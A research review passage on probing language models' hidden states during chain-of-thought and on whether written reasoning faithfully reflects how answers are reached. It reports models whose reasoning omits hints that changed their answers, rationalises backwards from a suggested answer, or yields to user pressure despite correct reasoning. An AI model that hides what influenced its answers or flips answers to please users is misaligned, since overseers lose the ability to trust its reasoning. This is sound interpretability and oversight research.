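A probe might also learn to recognise a hidden state's position in the chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state will produce a correct answer, and position helps predict this because patches from early in the chain work more often. The paper therefore compares each probe with a control trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.284, and in Qwen 2.5 7B the average lead was 0.263,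 so they had learned more than position.

### Could the question alone predict the answer?

Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the question shows how much usable information the model's own processing has added.

Kazei (2026) made this comparison on 784 factual questions in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. A probe used the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. It was compared with classifiers that used the question's words, subject, expected difficulty, and simple features such as its length and the years it mentions. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe beat the best of these classifiers by only 2.4 percentage points, less than its typical variation from one part of the data to another. Its lead was larger for predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, at 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B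 and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. On two other sets of questions, a correctness probe for Llama 3.2 3B led by 21 to 25 points. How much information the hidden state adds beyond the question therefore differs between models.

The design of a dataset can make this comparison impossible. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B that distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive questions with 100% accuracy. But each type of question came from its own dataset, and a probe trained to identify the dataset also scored 100%. When they removed everything in the hidden states that was linearly predictable from the dataset, the number of options and the response length, accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the probe had detected only the task format.

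That conclusion is too strong, because each type of reasoning came from its own dataset. Removing the information about one also removes the information about the other, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented types of reasoning. The steering test is better evidence. Pushing the model from one type of reasoning towards another had an effect that 5 of 20 random directions matched or exceeded.

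Once a model has started reasoning, the comparison should also include the text it has written. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that the hidden state from the first reasoning step predicted success with an AUROC of 0.787, which was 0.197 higher than that of a classifier using the text of the same step. The text classifier relied on weighted word counts, so a language model that read the question and the step might close much of the gap.

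### Reading the next name instead of the answer

Just before a model writes a name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce it. A probe for the final answer might therefore be detecting the candidate that the model is about to mention. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon separate these two signals with a method they call emission-controlled dual-target probing. They train two probes of the same kind at the same position, one to predict the next candidate the model will mention and the other to predict its final answer.

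Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of artificial puzzles in which the model follows rules to choose among about five candidates. Each candidate appears once in the puzzle, in the same role and at a random place, so the wording doesn't reveal the answer. Han and colleagues prompted Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to write out their reasoning and kept only the chains with correct answers. In each chain, they took the token just before the model first named a candidate it would later reject, if it had not yet named the correct one. The next candidate the model named was therefore never its final answer.

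The probe gives each candidate k a score,

sₖ = (Ux) · (Vaₖ)

where x is the hidden state, aₖ is the same model's vector for the candidate, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce each vector to four numbers. The candidate with the highest score is the prediction.

In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe read the next name with an accuracy of 0.966 and the final answer with an accuracy of 0.221. These need different chance levels. With five candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right 20% of the time. But the next name is never the correct answer here, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the correct answer would be choosing among four names and would be right 25% of the time. Averaged over the actual puzzles, the chance levels are 0.186 for the final answer and 0.234 for the next name. The gap between the two readings is

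(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 ≈ 0.70

with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 0.74. For Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracies were 0.867 and 0.240, and the gap was 0.575.

The final answer became readable only when Qwen3.5-4B was about to write it. The probe was at chance sixteen tokens before the model first named the answer in its conclusion. Its accuracy was 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell back to 0.389 two tokens after. Researchers who probed only at the last token before the answer would find a strong signal, and could mistake the model's preparation to write a word for a decision.

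The low score for the final answer is less surprising than the high score for the next name. Llama did no better than chance on these puzzles without written reasoning, so the models had probably not worked out the answer yet at the probed positions. The experiment shows that a candidate can be almost perfectly readable when the model is only about to mention it, but not that a decision the model has already made would be unreadable or missing from its internal state.

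It also cannot exclude a weak signal about the final answer. In a larger set of 883 positions, including some after the model had named the correct candidate, the probe's accuracy was 0.232, compared with a chance level of 0.187. The difference is small, but too large to attribute to sampling error.

### Was the probe sensitive enough?

A probe may score near chance because it can't detect a signal that is there. To check this, Han and colleagues added a known signal, the vector for the correct candidate, to each hidden state and retrained the probe. With the signal at full strength, the probe identified the final answer with an accuracy of 0.975. Accuracy fell to 0.317 at a tenth of that strength and to 0.249 at about a thirtieth, still above the 0.221 for unaltered states. Any natural signal of this form in Qwen3.5-4B must therefore be very weak. The model could still store its answer in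 another form that this probe can't detect.

The probe was less sensitive on a second task, logical deduction puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard collection, where it missed the planted signal at a tenth of full strength. The gap of 0.51 on that task is therefore weaker evidence about whether the final answer was present.

Two other controls supported the result for the next name. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. Neither did probes at random positions in the same chain, so the high accuracy was specific to the moment before a name was mentioned.

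Han and colleagues also tried larger probes, with up to 6.3 million weights, on hidden states from before the reasoning began. Accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 0.300 for the smallest probe to 0.959 for the largest, but accuracy on new puzzles stayed near chance. The larger probes had memorised the training puzzles, a risk Hewitt and Liang had warned about. These probes read a different position from those in the main experiment, so the results don't show whether a larger probe would find the final answer just before a mention.

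Han and colleagues looked for the early answers that Boppana's group had reported, but did not find them in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MMLU-Redux. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, their probe predicted the final letter with 29.4% accuracy, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. By the end, its accuracy was 91.5%. But the probe used only the latest 64 tokens, whereas Boppana's probes could use the whole chain so far and averaged 64.5% on a 7B model also distilled from R1. The narrower window may well explain the difference.

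In this model too, the probe predicted the next option mentioned much better than the final choice, but a control failed. Models tend to discuss options in order, so some "next option" labels are predictable without any relevant signal. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.426 instead of the expected score of about 0.333. Han and colleagues therefore did not count this result as support for their main finding.

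### When the final answer is easier to read

Han and colleagues then got the opposite result in another experiment. They set the rules before generating the data, although two earlier attempts with other models had failed their validity checks. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU with its built-in reasoning turned on, and an attention probe read the whole chain up to each position. The "next mention" was now the first option letter in the following 64 tokens. They tested the probes on 467 new questions, at every position where that letter differed from the model's final answer.

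The table shows how far each reading was above its chance level or, for MMLU, above the score from always guessing the most common letter. The differences are as published, and they don't always exactly equal the reading minus its baseline because some figures are medians over several training runs.

| Model and task | Next mention (points above baseline) | Final answer (points above baseline) | Difference |
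|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 73.2 | 3.5 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 62.3 | 4.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 49.4 | −0.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU, layer 22 | 23.0 | 62.8 | −39.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU, layer 31 | 17.3 | 57.6 | −40.3 |

In Qwen3-8B, a probe could predict the final answer before the model had mentioned any option, beating the baseline by 40.2 points. On the 242 questions where positions before and after the model first mentioned its eventual answer could be compared, the probe's accuracy was 0.731 before the mention and 0.900 after it. The probe wasn't just repeating the latest letter in the text, since that would have beaten the baseline by only 17.5 points.

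On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5% of the time. If the probe had learned to solve the questions itself, it would have tended towards the correct letter.

The size of the difference is harder to interpret because the final answer is easier to predict. It stays the same throughout a chain, while the next mention keeps changing. Guessing a single letter per question, chosen with perfect hindsight, would always match the final answer but would match the next mention at most 57.7% of the time.

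The reason the order reversed is also unclear. The two sets of experiments differ in the model, task, prompt, type of probe, positions, baselines, use of built-in reasoning and definition of the next mention, and several of these differences could matter. On DecisionDepth, the name was about to appear, whereas on MMLU the letter could be 64 tokens away, which makes it harder to predict. Models can also often recall the answers to MMLU questions without reasoning, so the model may have had an answer early on.

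Han and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the task by testing both Qwen models on both tasks with the newer method. In Qwen3.5-4B, the final answer was also easier to read on MMLU, by 35.6 points at layer 19, even though the next name had been much easier to read in the same model on DecisionDepth. The choice of model therefore probably isn't the whole explanation. This result is exploratory because the researchers wrote new rules for the test after some probes had failed a training check.

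The DecisionDepth half of the comparison produced no usable results because the probes for the next name did not train reliably. In Qwen3.5-4B, training error fell for only 2 of 12 probes. Han and colleagues don't conclude that the information was absent, since the earlier probe had found it easily in the same model. Without these results, it is unclear whether the task or the method reversed the order.

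### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Even if a probe can read the final answer early and accurately, that doesn't show that the model relies on this information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense couldn't help with this task because it never varied, yet probes could still tell past from present in new sentences with about 80% accuracy, much the same as for models trained on mixed tenses. Most of this information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. When the models started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to 60–63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

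Upcoming words can also be readable from a model's internal state without the model preparing them. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes "pre-caching", where a model computes something now only because it will be useful later, from "breadcrumbs", where the features that help predict the next word also happen to help predict later ones. It found little pre-caching in GPT-2 but more in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that pre-cached features in Gemma 2 contributed less to reading future words than features that directly help predict the next word.

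*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) takes successful probing as evidence of planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested one of that paper's examples, in which a model continues a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. A probe at the end of the prompt could predict fairly well which of four common animals Llama-3-8B would choose. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the hidden states at that position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the output switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually it did not change. The choice may also have depended on earlier positions in the prompt, but the state the probe read was not enough to determine it.

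Under one definition, a model plans a word only if an internal representation of the word causes the model both to write it and to prepare for it in the preceding text. One continuation contains "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives would suit many animals, so they don't show that the model was preparing for "fox". In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) used a similar definition and found that Gemma-2-2B switches between planning and improvising when it writes code. On a rhyming task, it only improvised. When it ended a line with "habit", the features for that word had no effect until the model was about to write it.

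A more general test is to erase the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, train a linear probe for a property, remove the direction it uses from the hidden states, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label. If w is a direction of length 1, the cleaned state is

h′ = h − (w · h)w

They tried this on BERT, which predicts a word from the text on both sides. Probes could tell with 85.1% accuracy whether a word started a phrase, but erasing this information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy essentially unchanged (94.0% before and 94.2% after). Erasing information about parts of speech reduced that accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 89.7%.

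An erasure test needs a comparison in which random directions are removed. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions to erase information about grammatical dependencies, and word-prediction accuracy fell to 7.1%. Removing 738 random directions reduced it to 12.3%, so most of the damage came from removing so much of the state.

The features a probe relies on can also differ partly from those that drive the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe that detects true statements in Gemma-2-9B. The features that mattered most to the probe and those that drove the model's output overlapped by about 12%. Removing the shared features changed up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that only the probe used and 1% for random ones.

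This may be why some interventions fail even when a probe works well. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked six open models to count identical items. A linear probe could read the count at the last prompt token, but changing the state along the probe's direction at that token almost never changed the answer. Replacing the whole final-layer state with one from another prompt made the model give that prompt's answer, even when the researchers reset the component along the probe's direction to its original value. In three models, shifting the state along the readable direction at the items also changed the answer, so an edit's effect depends on its location as well as its direction.

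Cox and colleagues changed answers by steering along their probe's direction, but Han and colleagues could not do so on DecisionDepth. They pushed Qwen3.5-4B's hidden states in the direction that most shifted the probe's prediction toward another candidate. As a check, they did the same at the point where the model states its answer, and the answer changed in none of 400 cases. Because the intervention failed even there, it couldn't show whether the model uses the signal elsewhere, and they drew no conclusion from it.

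In their second intervention, Han and colleagues took positions where the model was about to mention candidate B and replaced its whole layer-20 state with the state from just before it mentioned candidate C in the same chain. The model then mentioned C in 70.0% of 397 cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position in the chain. When the replacement came from before another mention of B, the model still mentioned B 98.2% of the time. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. The swapped state therefore contained information about which candidate the model would name next.

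The final answer changed in 0.5% of the swapped cases, compared with 0.3% when nothing was altered. Controlling which candidate the model mentioned next therefore had almost no effect on its final answer. This is consistent with the probe having read an upcoming word rather than a decision. But the swap replaced one state in one layer, and the model could still use the puzzle and its earlier reasoning to reach its original answer, so the experiment leaves open whether a final decision existed elsewhere in the model. The researchers describe the experiment as exploratory and had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none.

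### Checks for a convincing study

Han and colleagues recommend several checks and acknowledge that their own study lacks a complete comparison across tasks, enough wrong answers on DecisionDepth, and a steering method that works. A study that wants to show that a model has decided would need to report:

- **Memorisation:** the probe's accuracy on new questions, and the accuracy of the same kind of probe on random labels or on labels shuffled within each position.
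- **Text:** how well a capable language model predicts the answer from the question and the reasoning written so far. A word counter is too weak a comparison.
- **Next mention:** a second probe at the same positions for the next candidate the model will mention, with its own chance level. Results from positions where the next mention and the final answer differ should appear separately.
- **Sensitivity:** before any claim that an answer is absent, evidence that the probe trained properly and can find a planted signal, preferably in more than one form.
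- **Wrong answers:** results for questions the model gets wrong, where a probe that follows the model and one that solves the question give different predictions.
- **Repeated runs:** labels based on several continuations from the same point. If nine in ten continuations end in B but the recorded one ends in C, a probe that reads B is right about the model's leaning and still counts as wrong. Shkolnikov calls the underlying error, treating a sampled output as the model's preference, "selection misattribution".
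- **Causal role:** an intervention that demonstrably changes the answer where it should, compared with random changes of the same size. The study should measure its effects on the next mention and the final answer separately, and state beforehand how large an effect would count.

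## Does the written reasoning drive the final answer?

Reading a model's hidden states can show that an answer is present, but not whether the written reasoning produced it. Researchers test that by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes to match. Suppose a model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12, writes that the third side is 13, and answers 30. If they change the 13 to 16 and the model still answers 30 instead of 33, it must have got the 13 from somewhere other than the edited line.

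A chain of thought can influence the answer and still explain it poorly. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful chain. Its steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on those steps and not on a hidden factor, the text must disclose every critical cause, and the logic must be sound. Editing the text mainly tests the first condition. A model that leans towards "yes" might write a false date that supports "yes", then answer "yes" because of the date. Its chain would pass the test without revealing that the leaning led to the false date.

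### What each test can confuse

| Test | What researchers do | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut the chain off and force an answer | The model may give a partial result, or may be able to finish the work without writing it |
| Inserted mistake | Make one step wrong and let the model continue | The model may correct the mistake, openly or silently |
| Paraphrase | Reword the chain and let the model continue | The rewording may lose content, or the model may return to its own phrasing |
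| Filler text | Replace the chain with dots | The model may never have learned to make use of dots |
| Hidden hint | Suggest an answer in the prompt and check whether the chain mentions it | The model may mention a hint it didn't use, or the judge may miss a mention |
| Resampling | Have the model rewrite the chain from a given sentence many times | A sentence looks unimportant if the model would have made the same point later anyway |

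Tests that insert a mistake into the reasoning are especially hard to interpret. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the text, pointed out the mistake and corrected it (which is faithful reasoning), or corrected it silently. Barez and colleagues describe a chain that gives a triangle's longest side as 16 and then, without comment, uses 13 to calculate the perimeter. All three cases count as "same answer", so researchers have to read what the model wrote after the mistake to tell them apart.

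Barez and colleagues also object that an edited chain may be unlike anything the model would write. The model may then change its answer because the text is unusual, regardless of what the altered step contributed.

Resampling largely avoids this problem because the model writes every version itself. Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used it in *Thought Anchors* to measure the importance of single sentences. For each sentence, they compared the final answers from 100 continuations that kept it with those from continuations where the model wrote something with a different meaning in its place. The most influential sentences were typically those where the model made a plan or backtracked. Yamaguchi's group also used resampling to find that the opening sentence of a chain could determine whether a model refused a request.

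### The early results

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues rearranged the solved examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for whichever option they had chosen.

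In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the chains of a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. The chains averaged four sentences. In one test, they cut the chain off after each sentence and made the model answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. After an edit changed the 24% to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. None of the options was 6%, and the model chose 4.67%.

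The scores below are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over every point where the researchers cut or altered the chain.

| Task | Truncation | Inserted mistakes | Accuracy (%), without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 → 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 → 43 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 → 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 → 66 |
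| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 → 63 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 → 84 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 → 90 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 → 96 |

The model's answers therefore depended heavily on the written reasoning in algebra and hardly at all in easy science. Lanham and colleagues infer from LogiQA that reasoning can be faithful even when it doesn't raise accuracy. But the model got fewer than half of those questions right, so it was probably unsure of many answers, and almost any change to the text could have changed them. Counting how many answers change after a harmless edit would show how much of the 0.26 and 0.31 comes from this uncertainty.

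Replacing the chain with dots did not improve accuracy, so extra positions alone did not help this model. Barez and colleagues cite later work in which models did learn to use filler text, particularly after training designed for it. Rewording the chain left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against a code hidden in the phrasing. However, the researchers reworded only the beginning of each chain and had the model write the rest, where the model could have reintroduced a code.

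### Needing the reasoning and using it

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure, how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model. They conclude that reasoning becomes less faithful as models become more capable.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found a similar trend in other model families but questioned what it means. A weak model that always chooses option A also gives the same answer with and without reasoning. They corrected for this by dividing:

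normalised score = P(same answer with and without reasoning) / P(same letter after shuffling the options)

Across models and tasks, the original measure had almost no correlation with accuracy (R² = 0.025), but the normalised one correlated strongly with it (R² = 0.74). Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that the normalised measure reflects faithfulness.

Part of that correlation comes from the formula's correction, which gives accurate models high scores. A model that always chooses A never changes its answer and chooses the same letter every time after the options are shuffled, so it scores 1/1 = 1. A model that answers every question in a four-option set correctly also never changes its answer, but it chooses the same letter only a quarter of the time after shuffling, so it scores 1/0.25 = 4.

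A model that can answer a question without reasoning may still accurately describe how it answers it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that unchanged answers occurred mostly on questions where the model had a strong prior belief, while unfaithful reasoning was more common where its belief was weak. Checking whether the answer changes is therefore a poor substitute for directly testing whether the reasoning is faithful.

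### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) extended the question to reasoning models. In this kind of test, researchers add a hint suggesting an answer to the prompt, then count how often the chain of thought mentions the hint when the model switches to that answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

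Other studies give very different figures for R1. Barez and colleagues cite one in which R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, and *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8%. The studies used different questions, hints and judges, and the choice of judge alone can change the rate considerably. In *Lie to Me*, the overall rate across models was 69.7% with one classifier and 82.6% with another. The rate also depends on which text the judge reads. By a rough keyword count, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of the answers it gave the user.

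The study with the 59% figure also tested DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model and mentioned hints only 7% of the time. This gap is some of the better evidence that training a model to reason makes its text more revealing. But longer text also has more room to mention a hint, so the gap doesn't show that each step describes the computation more accurately.

Lindsey's group traced a model's internal computation on a trigonometry problem when the prompt suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like a forward derivation, including an intermediate value of 0.8. Internally, it had worked backwards from 4 to find a value that would lead to that answer.

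### Contradictions without a hint

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used ordinary questions to look for influences on a model's answers that its reasoning doesn't mention. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where answering "no" to both is a contradiction. One pair compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that the river was not south of the salt flat in 198 of 200 runs, reasoning from the hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it also answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs. In one of these, the model's reasoning was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

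The researchers flagged a pair when accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and the errors matched a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" on that type of question. They flagged 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. They estimate that about 2% of the pairs remain ambiguous after careful filtering, so ambiguity could account for the lowest rates but not for GPT-4o-mini's.

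These contradictions don't show that the model ignored its written reasoning when it answered. In about half of the flagged pairs for a typical model, only the stated facts were inconsistent, such as different release dates for the same film. The answer may well have followed from the date the model had just written. The text doesn't show why the model recalled one date for one question and another for its reverse. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the model leans towards one answer, but acknowledge that the wording of the question could also affect which facts it recalls. In about another 18% of flagged pairs, the model cited consistent facts but changed its argument, so a difference in recall can't explain the contradiction.

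They also found faulty steps in solutions that reached the correct answer to problems from the Putnam, a hard university mathematics competition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning turned off, tried one example with n = 2, then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n ≥ 2. When shown that step separately, it recognised that the deduction was invalid. Its written solution contains no valid argument for the answer, so the model either guessed it or found it by a method it didn't write down. Such faulty steps were less common in reasoning models.

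### Where along the chain do steps stop helping?

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the effect of damaging each step on a model's confidence. They used three tasks: choosing the bracket that closes a nested string (Dyck-n), drawing conclusions from rules such as "every wumpus is a zumpus" (PrOntoQA), and GSM8K. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and computed

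NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

where LD is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the best wrong one, divided by a constant for each model. If the difference falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. If it rises to 6, NLDD is −50, so damaging the reasoning has made the model more confident in the correct answer. The constant is meant to make models comparable, but it cancels out of the formula and has no effect on the result.

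The "horizon" is the step, excluding the first, with the highest average NLDD. The probes read the nesting depth for Dyck-n, the final truth value for PrOntoQA, and the type of arithmetic operation for GSM8K.

| Model | Task | NLDD | Horizon | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Dyck-n | 8.0 | step 11 of 12 | 81.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | PrOntoQA | 84.3 | step 16 of 16 | 91.7 |
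| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | GSM8K | 96.1 | step 5 of 8 | 81.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dyck-n | 0.6 | step 11 of 12 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PrOntoQA | 20.6 | step 16 of 16 | 91.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 96.7 | step 6 of 8 | 71.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Dyck-n | 12.4 | step 9 of 12 | 82.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | PrOntoQA | −52.5 | step 11 of 16 | 91.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 61.5 | step 6 of 8 | 74.2 |

Ye and colleagues place the horizon at 70–85% of the chain and conclude that later steps contribute little or do harm, but the values they report range from 63% to 100%. When the horizon is step 16 of 16, there are no later steps to which this conclusion could apply. They also acknowledge that a low score near the end may only mean that the earlier steps were already sufficient.

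The models may not have written the reasoning either. They could generate at most 30 tokens, and all three scored 100% on GSM8K, which suggests that they read solutions supplied with the dataset and added only the answer. In that case, the experiment shows how models use reasoning they are given, which may differ from how they use their own.

On PrOntoQA, probe accuracy did not indicate how much a model's answer depended on its written reasoning. The probes were almost equally accurate in all three models, yet damaging the reasoning text greatly reduced DeepSeek's confidence, slightly reduced Llama's and increased Gemma's. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma had computed its answer in advance and that the chain distracted it. The edits may also have contributed. One replaced "every wumpus is a zumpus" with "no wumpus is a zumpus", and a negative word could push a model towards answering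 "false". Scoring true and false conclusions separately would test this.

On Dyck-n, the probes predicted the nesting depth from Gemma's hidden states with 82.0% accuracy, although the model never gave the correct bracket. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had the right structure internally but failed to use it. However, each step of the text states the current depth, and the probe uses the hidden state at the end of that step, so it may only have detected the number stated in the text.

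### Answers that change while the reasoning holds

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Yubo Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) describes written reasoning that stays right while the answer goes wrong. A model answered a question and then faced eight rounds of pressure, such as "Are you sure?" or a suggested wrong answer. In one case, Qwen3-32B reasoned its way back to option C, wrote that the answer was C, and then told the user D.

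The researchers looked at the first round in which a correct answer turned wrong. A language model that could not see the question judged which answer the reasoning had reached. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B's reasoning still reached the correct answer in 50.7% of these cases with its reasoning mode on, and in 12.8% with it off. The researchers conclude that reasoning creates the mismatch between the written reasoning and the final answer.

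The raw counts suggest a milder conclusion, because most of the rise in the percentage of wrong answers with correct text comes from reasoning preventing other wrong answers. With reasoning off, 179 answers turned wrong, and the text was still right in about 23 of them. With reasoning on, 67 turned wrong, and the text was right in about 34. Cases of correct text with a wrong answer therefore rose by only about 11, while the other wrong answers fell from about 156 to 33.

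Li's group also measured the probabilities of the answer letters directly after the reasoning. In 84% of the cases where correct reasoning preceded a wrong answer, the correct letter was the most likely one, with an average probability of 0.82. They infer that something overrides the answer as the model writes its reply, especially when the user has suggested a particular wrong letter. Chance may also explain some of these errors. If the system samples its replies, a model that gives the correct letter a probability of 0.82 will still output another letter 18% of the time, and looking only at wrong answers selects those cases. Sampling many replies after the same reasoning would show how often the override happens.

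*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) also reports that when a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two prompts, its two chains of thought were 96% as similar as chains that led to the same answer. GPT-4o was the exception, because its reasoning changed with its answer. But the comparison left out the statements in which models explained what they had relied on, and those statements could contain the difference that led to the other answer.

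### Can reasoning be faithful and leave out an influence?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that tests with hints count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model computes many things in parallel, and a readable text can describe only some of them, but leaving one out doesn't make the rest false. Barez and colleagues agree that a chain needn't report every internal computation, but they require it to include all the critical causes, and a hint that changed the answer is one of those. Much of this dispute is therefore about the definition of "faithful".

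Zaman and Srivastava also ran an experiment in which they replaced each chain that did not mention a hint with three dots. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, so those chains had influenced the answers even though they were incomplete.

They then sampled many chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this chance was close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B with 16 chains. They take the increase as a sign that the model's reasoning used the hint all along but only sometimes mentioned it. But if each chain independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would give 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. A model that mentioned the hint only occasionally would therefore produce the same rise, and somebody monitoring a model usually sees only one chain. The smaller models hardly ever mentioned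 hints in metadata or visual markers, however many chains the researchers sampled.

Their strongest experiment splits the effect of a hint in two. Let x be the question, xₕ the question with the hint, c the chain written without it, cₕ the chain written with it, and p the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)
indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose p is 0.10 with no hint, 0.30 when only the question contains the hint, and 0.35 when the model sees the original question with the chain generated from the hinted question. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.25. The professor hint's indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three smaller models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains did not mention the hint.

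The indirect effect shows that the written reasoning carries part of the hint's influence to the answer. But the model may still have chosen its answer first and written the reasoning to justify it. Such reasoning would also support the hinted answer, so any model reading it would become more likely to give that answer.

### Is the real reasoning in the hidden states?

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) compares three explanations for the benefits of reasoning: they come from the hidden states, from the written text, or from extra computation of any kind. Wang favours hidden states as the default explanation for three reasons. Written chains often omit factors that influenced the answer. Probes sometimes find information in hidden states before it appears in the text, or when the output is misleading. Researchers have also improved models' reasoning by steering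 a few internal features, and have built models that reason in vectors instead of text.

Wang grants that the other explanations hold in some settings. If a model writes a program and a separate solver runs it to get the answer, the text clearly determines the result. Extra computation also helps, on some tasks even when it consists of filler, but that alone doesn't explain why particular internal features matter. Wang would give up the default view if experiments with equal amounts of computation repeatedly showed that editing the text had more effect than editing hidden states, or that extra computation alone produced the same gains.

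The evidence from probes is too weak to support this argument, since early signals about correctness mostly reflect how hard the question is. Models that reason in vectors show that reasoning without text is possible, but they don't show that ordinary models work that way. Steering usually changes the text as well as the hidden states, so it rarely shows which of them affects the answer.

The written reasoning and the hidden states are also hard to separate in principle, because the tokens determine the hidden states. The text can carry the whole computation forward without describing it, just as a program that adds ten to each number it stores can still compute with those numbers. Researchers still dispute whether models use the words as a human reader would. They often do, at least in part. Cox's group changed more than half of some models' answers by making the reasoning misleading, and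 Scalena's group changed many by corrupting the numbers in it.

### Does reasoning bring the internal state and the answer together?

None of these studies shows that reasoning makes a model's internal state and its written answer agree more closely. A direct test would ask the same questions with and without reasoning, read the model's answer from its hidden states just before it states the answer, and count how often the two match. It would need to report right and wrong answers separately, since easy questions would produce agreement with or without reasoning.

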